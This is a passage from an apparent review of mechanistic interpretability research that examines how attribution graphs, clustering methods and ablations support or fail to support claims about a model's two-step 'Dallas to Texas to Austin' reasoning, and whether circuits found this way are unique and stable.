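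Removing any one cluster other than the first three in the table left "Austin" between 94.1% and 98.4%. Many of these clusters have labels for other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids", and probably contribute little to this answer. But some may matter more than these results indicate, because removing one cluster can have little effect if another can substitute for it.

Removing the capital cluster had the same effect on two other questions. The model answered "California" with 87.1% probability when the correct answer was Sacramento, and "Georgia" with 96.5% when it was Atlanta. Removing the clusters for particular places gave less consistent results. Without the "Los Angeles California" cluster, "Sacramento" was still at 89.1%. On the Atlanta question, the model favoured "Georgia" after most of the ablations, so it probably gets this question wrong even without any ablation. Removing the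 "Georgia Savannah" cluster lowered "Atlanta" to 5.5% and raised "Columbia", the capital of South Carolina, to 4.9%. The ADAG results therefore support the step from state to capital on all three questions, but clearly support a separable representation of the state on only one or two.

### A larger model and a harder task

The team repeated the experiment in Qwen3 32B, which has about four times as many parameters. They found the circuit cleaner than Llama's, even though the model has more neurons. On the Dallas question, removing 14 of the 16 clusters they report left the probability of "Austin" above 99%. Removing the cluster "Austin Dallas capital" lowered it to 2.6%. The most likely output was then probably the letter O, at 66.0%, followed by "S" and "Sac", so the model seems to have been starting the names of other capitals.

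Removing the other influential cluster in Qwen, labeled "Sacramento S-capitals", lowered the probability of "Austin" to 1.0%. Formatting symbols became the most likely output, followed by "City" and "Dallas". Arora and colleagues interpret the cluster as a broad one for capitals, which fits the ablation much better than the label does. From the label alone, a reader would expect the cluster to be irrelevant to a question about Texas.

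Addition was harder to analyze. ADAG used 256 clusters for the 10,000 addition prompts, and some had understandable patterns, such as one that was most active for sums near 40 and 140. But on 18 + 24, removing any one cluster or doubling its activations did not change the model's answer of 42, whose probability never fell below 70%. This is expected if the model adds numbers through many overlapping rules of thumb, as earlier research suggests, but it also means that these tests cannot confirm what any one cluster does.

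Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a case where Llama sometimes gives harmful medical advice and found clusters whose activations affected how often it did so.

### Probe prompting

Researchers can also find out what a feature does by testing it on new prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) does this for Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder. A language model lists the main concepts in a prompt and its answer, then writes four or five short probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules assign each feature a role based on where it fires across the probes. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group, while one that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before "Austin" goes into a "Say (Austin)" group.

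A single prompt can give the wrong idea of what a feature does. One feature fires weakly on the final "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a detector for that word. But in a probe that ends with "the capital city", it fires about 17 times as strongly on "the". In both cases "capital" comes next, so the rules classify the feature as one for saying "capital".

On the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, while a human-made version had placed 21 features in five. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human-made ones for 38, a difference too small to matter. Random features from the same layers never succeeded, and features chosen only for their high influence in the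 graph succeeded for at most six states.

In a larger test on all pairs of states, the swap worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. It worked less well in some other domains, with 41.7% for the founders of companies and 18.9% for painters' first names. For both the real and random features, a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked after a search over strengths. The combinations include amplifying only the features for the answer, so a successful swap doesn't necessarily test the step through the state. It is still good evidence that the groups contain the right kind of features.

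In three of the four domains, the random groups of features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they didn't move the model towards the intended answer. If the experiment had only measured whether the original answer became less likely, the random groups would have seemed to work.

### Asking a language model to do the sorting

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from the texts it fires on and the tokens it promotes, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph. On 100 capital questions in Gemma 2 2B, half with a state as the middle step and half with a country, the method found a group for the correct state or country 97 times. Suppressing that group generally made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying the group made the answer more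 likely.

The sorting model is given the prompt and the likely answers, so it can look for a Texas step, as a person can. ADAG's clustering uses only the numerical profiles, so it can't do this. The steering results show that the features in these groups matter, but the result of 97 out of 100 is not independent evidence that someone who didn't expect a middle step would find one.

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. They gave a language model a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and it had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It picked correctly 66.6% of the time for human-made groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method because it formed its groups from the same descriptions. The difference disappeared when the model had to match the group to actual texts.

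A high score on such tests doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. On addition prompts, the groups scored 87% on the first test, but only 12 of 1,885 group names described any part of a method for adding numbers. Most of the names referred to digits or symbols in the question. A group called "plus sign", for example, can be consistent without explaining how the model adds the numbers.

The researchers also tried their method on raw neurons, traced with ADAG's code. It grouped only 21.6% of neurons, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features, and they suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. That would count against the claim that neurons are already readable. But they kept about 150 neurons per graph and only about 45 features, so the neuron graphs probably included more minor nodes, and the method grouped similar numbers of each (32 neurons and 27 features). For a question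 about Burlington, the method found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons, which is a stronger reason to doubt the claim.

### What people still decide

All three methods depend on choices made in advance. Birardi and Paulo set their thresholds by hand on trial circuits and did not test how much these thresholds affect the results. Their probes also cover only the concepts a language model lists beforehand, so they could miss an unexpected middle step. In ADAG, people choose the set of prompts, the cut-off for including a neuron and the number of clusters.

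Someone also has to decide which graphs are worth attention. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had a language model rate them. They reviewed the ten most promising and found two interesting. Tan, Kabir and colleagues automate more of this work in *Circuit Oracle*, using agents that explore a graph to answer a question in plain language, but a person still has to ask the question.

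The number of clusters affects the picture more directly than any other choice. Arora and colleagues set it by hand to 64 for the capitals, 256 for addition and 20 for the medical case. With 50 capital questions, 64 clusters allow about one per question and a few general ones, while with 16, several states would have to share a cluster. Automation can make it practical to trace many more circuits, but the number of parts found in each depends partly on the number of clusters the researcher chose.

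## What the Dallas circuit shows and what it leaves out

Researchers usually conclude from the Dallas experiments that the model passes through Texas on its way to Austin. Their argument has three premises:

1. Features that represent Texas are active when the model processes the prompt.
2. These features have high attribution to the answer "Austin".
3. Changing these features changes the answer as the two-step account predicts.

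All three premises hold up fairly well for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "passes through Texas" means. It could mean that a route through Texas contributes to the answer, that the model needs this route, or that it has no other. The evidence for the first claim, the weakest, is good, but the premises alone don't establish the other two.

### From active features to a mechanism

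Researchers can easily show that Texas features are active, but this is little evidence that the model uses them to find the capital. A model might represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas" and still find the capital some other way.

The premise also depends on the features' labels, which people can get wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues checked arithmetic features on every pair of numbers up to 99 and found that they had mislabelled several. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can check a Texas feature so thoroughly. Lindsey and colleagues mention that one of Haiku's Texas features fires on text about the state's law and government, which they consider not especially relevant to the Dallas prompt. They may be right, but a capital is the seat of a state's government,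 so the feature could represent part of the answer as well as the middle step.

High attribution shows only that the Texas features contribute to the answer in the replacement model. Evidence that they do so in the original model has to come from the interventions, since changing a feature that plays no part in the answer should have no systematic effect on the answer.

However, the interventions are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically change several features at once, try the intervention at different layers, and use the layer with the largest effect. This makes it easier to change the answer, but not easier to change it to "Sacramento" in particular. A strong injection can also reveal a connection that the model hardly uses at normal strength. The California swap therefore shows that the model can get from a state to its capital, but inhibiting "Texas" is better evidence that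 it does so on this prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues also chose the example from their successes. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That selection doesn't weaken the evidence about Dallas, but a typical prompt may not have such a readable middle step.

### The direct path from Dallas to Austin

Haiku's graph also has positive connections directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to a coherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in biology in which one part influences another both directly and through an intermediate, with both routes having the same effect. They found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. For example, when they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan and features that promote any sport both supported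 "basketball".

The inhibition tests don't show which route contributes more to "Austin". Suppose the Texas group adds *T* to the lead of "Austin" over the next most likely capital, and everything else adds *D*. The normal lead is *T* + *D*. If a researcher fixes the group at −*k* times its normal activation, and the effects are roughly linear, the lead becomes:

*D* − *kT*

The answer changes when *D* is less than *kT*. A changed answer therefore shows that the Texas group normally supplies more than half of the lead if *k* is 1, but only that it supplies more than a third if *k* is 2. The stronger the intervention a researcher needs to change the answer, the less the result reveals about the group's normal share.

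*D* includes any Texas features that the dictionary missed or the researchers left out of the group, so it doesn't measure the direct path either. The same problem affects the ablation of the "Dallas Texas" cluster in Llama, because neurons outside the cluster may also represent Texas.

A more informative test would suppress the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their normal activations. If the lead barely changed, the direct path would matter little. A large drop would mean that the model relies on something about Dallas other than its state.

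Even the direct connection in the graph may not be a one-step association in the model. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through later layers. With a cross-layer transcoder, the repeated Copenhagen features collapse into features in the first layer, and the exchange with Denmark disappears. The Dallas graph for Haiku also uses a cross-layer transcoder, so a "Dallas" feature that writes to many later layers could skip a Texas step and make an indirect route look direct. The direct paths in Gemma 2 2B make it less likely that the shortcut is only an artifact of Haiku's dictionary, but they don't rule this out for any particular connection.

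### A sum of cues or a lookup

Even if the route through Texas is real, the model could combine the state with the request for a capital in more than one way. It might output "Austin" because that is the word both groups promote, as in the earlier calculation, where one group promoted Texan words and another promoted capitals. Or it might use the combination of "Texas" and "capital" to look up a stored fact. Haiku's graph is consistent with both, because the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups each promote "Austin" directly and also through the "say Austin" group.

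The two accounts make different predictions about how much one group contributes when the other is inactive. With invented numbers, the logit of "Austin" might be:

| Active groups | Sum of cues | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "Texas" only | 3 | 0.5 |
| "Say a capital" only | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If the answer is a sum, each group adds the same amount whether or not the other is active. If it is a lookup, most of the effect requires both groups to be active. Adding the first and last rows and subtracting the middle two measures this difference, giving 0 for the sum and 4 for the lookup. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group at a time, which leaves out the row with neither group active, so this calculation can't be done from those experiments.

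Other behaviours suggest that models often add up partial cues. In their review of work on circuits, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how models find a rhyme for "bent". The graphs contain features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. Some of these are wrong on their own, but together they favour suitable words. The reviewers don't know whether the model works this way or whether the transcoder has split one feature into several imperfect ones.

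The reviewers raise a similar doubt about lookups when models add numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task instead contain "lookup table features", each for a particular combination of inputs. The reviewers think transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not for preserving the relations between inputs.

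This finding concerns numbers, but something similar could happen with states. A model might represent places as points in a continuous space, and a sparse dictionary could still describe that space with separate features for Texas and California. Swapping those features would then move the model from one point to another. We would expect the answer "Sacramento" whether the model's representation is discrete or continuous, so the swap's success is not evidence that the model has a discrete Texas unit. Llama's Texas neurons are somewhat better evidence because no dictionary created them, but the group has only two neurons, and people chose them by hand.

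None of this contradicts the claim that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. A sum that includes a Texas cue and a lookup that uses Texas as its key both depend on the state. Only a lookup from "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin" would skip the state. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues make a related distinction when they call attribution graphs "execution traces", records of how a model handled one input. A graph can show the steps to "Austin" on this prompt, but it can't directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

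### Intermediate steps in other questions

The Dallas result fits earlier work on two-step recall in which the model doesn't write out the intermediate step, but that work also shows how much the mechanism can vary. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found weaker evidence for the second step than for the first. The California swap matters because it tests the second step, from the state to its capital.

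The later experiments in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 32B are useful replications, but they all concern capitals. The names of states and countries are common in text, so models have had many chances to learn them. A model might use a quite different process to answer a question about the mother of a little-known singer.

Haiku doesn't always compute the intermediate answer that a person would expect. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found no clear evidence for the steps they had expected, in which the model works out that bananas are yellow and then compares this with the colour in the question. Instead, some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in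 the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The same heads seemed to play similar roles for "18+5=23?", again without clear signs that the model had computed the sum first. In the banana example, a researcher who had assumed a middle step could have labelled some active feature "yellow" and taken that as confirmation. The swap makes the evidence for Texas stronger, but the banana example shows why a plausible sequence of steps is not enough to establish how the model reached its answer.

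### Why the model attended to "Dallas"

The Dallas graph shows information moving from "Dallas" to the last word, but not why the attention heads attended to "Dallas", because attribution treats attention patterns as constants.

For some prompts, this omits the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph connected the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", which shows that the model repeated a word it had read but not why it attended to that word. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph connected the letter B to the answer "B" without showing how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

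The Dallas graph is more informative because the Texas step takes place in the features and not only in the attention patterns. However, it may understate the influence of "state" and "containing", since these words could affect where the attention heads attend and the graph doesn't show that effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the same kind of omission explains why "National" had almost no influence in the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N".

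Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention. A head computes a score for each pair of positions, then converts the scores into weights. If *x* is the residual stream at the position that receives information, *y* is the stream at an earlier position, and *W* is a matrix fixed by training, the score in a standard attention layer is:

score = *x*ᵀ*W y*

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to write both vectors as sums of features. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the feature activations at the two positions, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the corresponding directions, then:

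score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*u*ᵢᵀ*W v*ⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Suppose a feature for needing a place name has an activation of 2 at "is", a feature for cities has an activation of 3 at "Dallas", and their interaction in one head is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the head's score for "Dallas". If no other pair contributes to that score and the score for "capital" is 1, the head gives "Dallas" e², or about 7.4, times as much weight as "capital".

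The decomposition explains the attention scores better than it explains the attention weights, because each weight depends on the scores at every position. A head might attend to "Dallas" because its score there is high or because something has lowered the scores everywhere else. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative contributions at every position, but they still have to search the list by hand for the important ones.

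The researchers also had to work out which heads carried each connection in the graph. When two features are several layers apart, information can travel between them through many sequences of heads. With 12 heads per layer, it can pass through any one of them or skip the layer through the residual stream, which gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes across five layers. The researchers avoided this by placing autoencoder features after every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer. Unlike transcoder features, however, these features don't bypass the MLP blocks' nonlinearities, so the attributions may apply less well to other prompts.

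With this method, the researchers found that the heads behind the "Sally" answer attended to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", only in the part of the heads that computes attention, Haiku stopped repeating the name and gave common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the others. The other heads had apparently been compensating, so here too a weak intervention could make an important part look unimportant.

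Researchers at Fudan University's OpenMOSS group add attention to the graph in a different way. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Lorsa, a sparse replacement for a model's attention layers that is meant to separate them into parts with understandable roles. The group combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now make graphs with this method for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each Lorsa node, the site lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention from one position to another.

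Neuronpedia uses the Dallas prompt as an example, so the graph can now include nodes for the transfer that earlier versions left unexplained. However, replacing the attention layers as well as the MLP blocks means more of the graph describes an approximation of the model. The Lorsa nodes need testing in the original model, as the Texas features did.

A third option is to make the model's own attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares an ordinary GPT-2 model with one trained further to use fewer attention connections. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution scores. Its circuits are much easier to read, but the training changes the model, so they may not describe how the original one worked.

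### Error nodes and inactive features

Even if attention were explained, the error nodes would remain unexplained. In Kamath and colleagues' multiple-choice example, features for a correct answer guided attention to 1945, but much of what had produced those features was hidden in error nodes.

Researchers measure this gap with a replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error nodes. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. The score tends to fall as paths get longer. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence along a three-step path is free of errors.

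Progress has been gradual. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), letting a transcoder distribute its 360 active features per token freely across layers, instead of fixing the number in each layer, improved the average replacement score over 100 prompts by 0.04. The largest dictionary for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, even with an average of 235 active features per token.

The Dallas interventions don't depend on a complete graph, because they take place in the original model, which includes all the computation that the dictionary missed. If suppressing "Texas" changes the model's answer, the effect is real. The errors matter more for claims about what the model doesn't do. An error node at "Dallas" might carry another representation of Texas, or part of the direct association with Austin, and the graph would not identify either. In extreme cases, the graph reveals almost nothing.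 For example, when Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the obfuscated words were error nodes.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. If something similar happens on the Dallas prompt, the model answers "Austin" partly because features like these are inactive, and the graph would not show this. Features that make the answer less likely are easier to find when they are active. Haiku has one that lowers the probability of "Austin" in contexts where it is the likely next word, perhaps to moderate the model's confidence.

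### When a replacement model takes a different route

A replacement model can also be accurate and still misleading. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could perfectly reproduce every activation in its training data but have learned a different function, and that the difference would show only on unfamiliar inputs. Adding error nodes makes the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly on one prompt, but the two models may still respond differently when something changes.

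The researchers made the same change in both models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The effects were therefore broadly similar at first, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and much worse on their size, so training a bigger transcoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

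The path from Dallas to Austin crosses many layers, so these errors apply to it. They make the graph unreliable for judging how strongly each part affects the next, but they matter less for the direction of the main effects, which Lindsey and colleagues confirmed in Haiku itself.

Making the replacement's predictions more accurate may not help either. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring its predictions closer to the original model's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The transcoder reproduced the output better without accounting for more of the computation behind it.

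### A check against a known mechanism

For the Dallas prompt, nobody has an independent account of the mechanism to compare with the graph, so Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that other researchers had already partly explained. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer must be later than 11. They found MLP neurons that together lower the logits of earlier years and raise those of later ones, whatever the starting year.

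Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and traced this one sentence. For each of the ten most likely outputs, the researchers took the 16 most influential features. They then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature contributed to every possible two-digit answer.

The method found relevant parts without the careful interventions of the earlier study. Several of the most influential features favoured later years, and the texts that activated them often contained increasing numbers. One feature responded to a later date in Roman numerals. Someone who didn't already know that the model was comparing numbers could have learned it from this graph.

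The details matched the known mechanism less closely. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones, and also fired in phrases such as "pros and cons", which have no obvious connection with the length of a war.

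These features make GPT-2 small look as if it uses a collection of special cases and rough preferences, while its neurons suggest a more general comparison. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from the way sparse transcoders learn. Goodfire also suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may have included irrelevant ones, and that its measure of each feature's contribution, which was designed for ordinary transformers, may not suit a transcoder. The existing explanation of the known mechanism is also incomplete, so some of the differences could reflect real parts of the model that the earlier researchers missed.

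The result supports reading the Dallas graph cautiously, because circuit tracing found the kind of computation GPT-2 small was doing but gave a doubtful account of how that computation was divided up within the model. Readers can reasonably trust the Texas step more than the exact set of features that represents it, especially since evidence from Llama's neurons and the interventions in Haiku supports the same step.

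### The claim for the Dallas prompt

The evidence supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku forms an internal representation of Texas when it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and that this representation helps cause the answer "Austin" by supplying information about which state's capital to name. At least one other path in the graph connects Dallas to Austin without a separate Texas step, and how much it contributes is unknown.

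## Whether a different circuit would pass the same tests

Suppose a circuit has nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so that the behaviour survives with the circuit alone and disappears without it. If a different circuit would have scored just as well, these scores don't justify calling the first one the mechanism rather than the other. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a unique value for it, and several groups have examined whether circuits are identifiable in this sense.

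The most direct check would be to test every possible circuit, which is infeasible for a model as large as Llama 3.1 8B. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks small enough to search exhaustively.

### Every circuit in a small network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Then they ran each subnetwork without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that doesn't matter, so this number alone could exaggerate the problem.

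However, an explanation also has to describe what the neurons in a circuit do, and XOR can be computed in more than one way. One method computes "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*", then checks whether either is true. A single neuron can also fit several descriptions. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If any activation above 0.25 counts as true, the neuron computes "or", but if the threshold is 0.75, it computes "and". Méloux and colleagues accepted any description of a neuron that was consistent with the descriptions of the neurons feeding into it. The perfect circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, and more than 45,000 in total.

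The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step of the algorithm to the value it would have for different inputs, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. The swap from Texas to California in Haiku was a looser test of the same kind. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm. A successful swap is therefore good evidence that the chosen parts can play the proposed role, but it doesn't rule out a different algorithm or a different set of parts.

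The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone, each only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

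These counts are high partly because the circuit search checked only whether each circuit gave the right output. A completeness check would probably have excluded some of the 85.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model, and several explanations can do that equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

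The pragmatic view is reasonable for some purposes. Someone who wants Haiku to answer "Sacramento" needs only one set of features that works. But someone who wants to know whether the model could still reach "Austin" without its Texas features needs to know which other sets would work. Accepting the pragmatic view also means no longer claiming that a circuit is *the* way the model produces an answer, which is how people often understand circuits.

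Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one in these experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different account. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in combining several kinds of test and in stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They accept that their networks are very unlike language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should explain why. Their counts can't be extrapolated to a large model.

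### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so it matters how well the usual scores separate good circuits from bad ones. Two studies from 2024 gave reasons to doubt these scores.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined three published circuits. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing names in GPT-2 small, which had originally scored 87%. Miller and colleagues varied three choices: whether to ablate nodes or edges, whether to replace activations with averages or with values from another sentence, and whether to distinguish between token positions. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below zero to above 100%. The version they thought best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%.

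The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On the real prompts, the second method also gave substantially higher scores, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

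These differences are harder to dismiss if, as Miller and colleagues argue, there is no single correct ablation. Their example is a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because its weights come from a hand-written program. At each position, it computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the signal to zero removes the position information, and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Three automatic discovery methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined with the same kind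 of ablation the methods used.

### Testing six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal standards for a circuit into statistical tests. On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. After the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge from an irrelevant path. The researchers approximated irrelevant paths by adding random paths to the circuit.

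Two circuits in hand-programmed models passed all three tests. Two others came from very small transformers: one for continuing repeated text, which passed the last two tests, and one for completing Python documentation, which passed only the last. The two circuits in GPT-2 small, one for names and one for the year a war ended, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit and about half from the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

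For both behaviours, at least one other circuit does about as well as the published one. This is a mild form of non-uniqueness, because a trimmed circuit may describe the same mechanism with fewer unnecessary parts. The published circuits were also far from arbitrary, since both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

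Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, later tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They took known circuits and made alternatives of the same size by replacing some of their parts. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts.

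When the researchers filled in the missing signals with activations from other prompts, the worse of two rival circuits got a higher faithfulness score in 4.4–7.8% of pairs on four language-model tasks. The loss in performance was usually small, averaging between one and four percentage points. With zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 53.4% of pairs on the year task, which is about chance, and the average loss was 25.5 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to zero ablation, because the researchers also used activations from other prompts in the final measurement. Still, among circuits produced by real discovery methods, the worse one scored higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs even without zero ablation.

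Geng and colleagues think this happens partly because ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit can then score well because it works on those unusual inputs, even if it poorly describes what happens in the intact model. In 96 of 100 cases selected because the error persisted, restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking. A better search method would not fix this, because even if the search finds a better circuit, that circuit can score too low to be chosen.

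### How much a circuit changes with the data

The results of discovery methods also depend on the prompts used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for a family of methods that use gradients to score edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. They first computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by intervention. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With the gradient estimate, it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds considerable noise to effects that already vary.

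They then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with replacement, so each left out about a third of the prompts and repeated others. They reran the whole discovery process on each dataset. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average hides large differences, as these results show. "Error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

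| Task | Model | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Names | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Years | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |

For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the method found the same circuit every time. For names in Llama, the circuits usually gave the wrong answer, so the low overlap between them is weak evidence of whether the model has many good circuits. The result for years is more worrying, because those circuits matched the model on about four-fifths of prompts but shared less than half their edges by this measure.

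In the chat version of the same Llama model, two settings of the method gave year circuits with 10 and 28 edges and nearly identical errors of 0.20 and 0.19. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

There is also some evidence of a common core. When the researchers varied many settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, the resulting 330 circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues point out that their measure weights all edges equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by minor edges that vary. They also caution that a unique circuit could still exist, since some of the instability may come from small samples and poor approximations. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, a threshold that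 none of the Llama circuits in the table reaches.

### Keeping only the stable parts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of resampling to build the circuit. They delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability *p*, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a part if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ of them. Otherwise they abstain, which in practice also leaves the part out of the final circuit.

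They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these decisions are stable under any *r* changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

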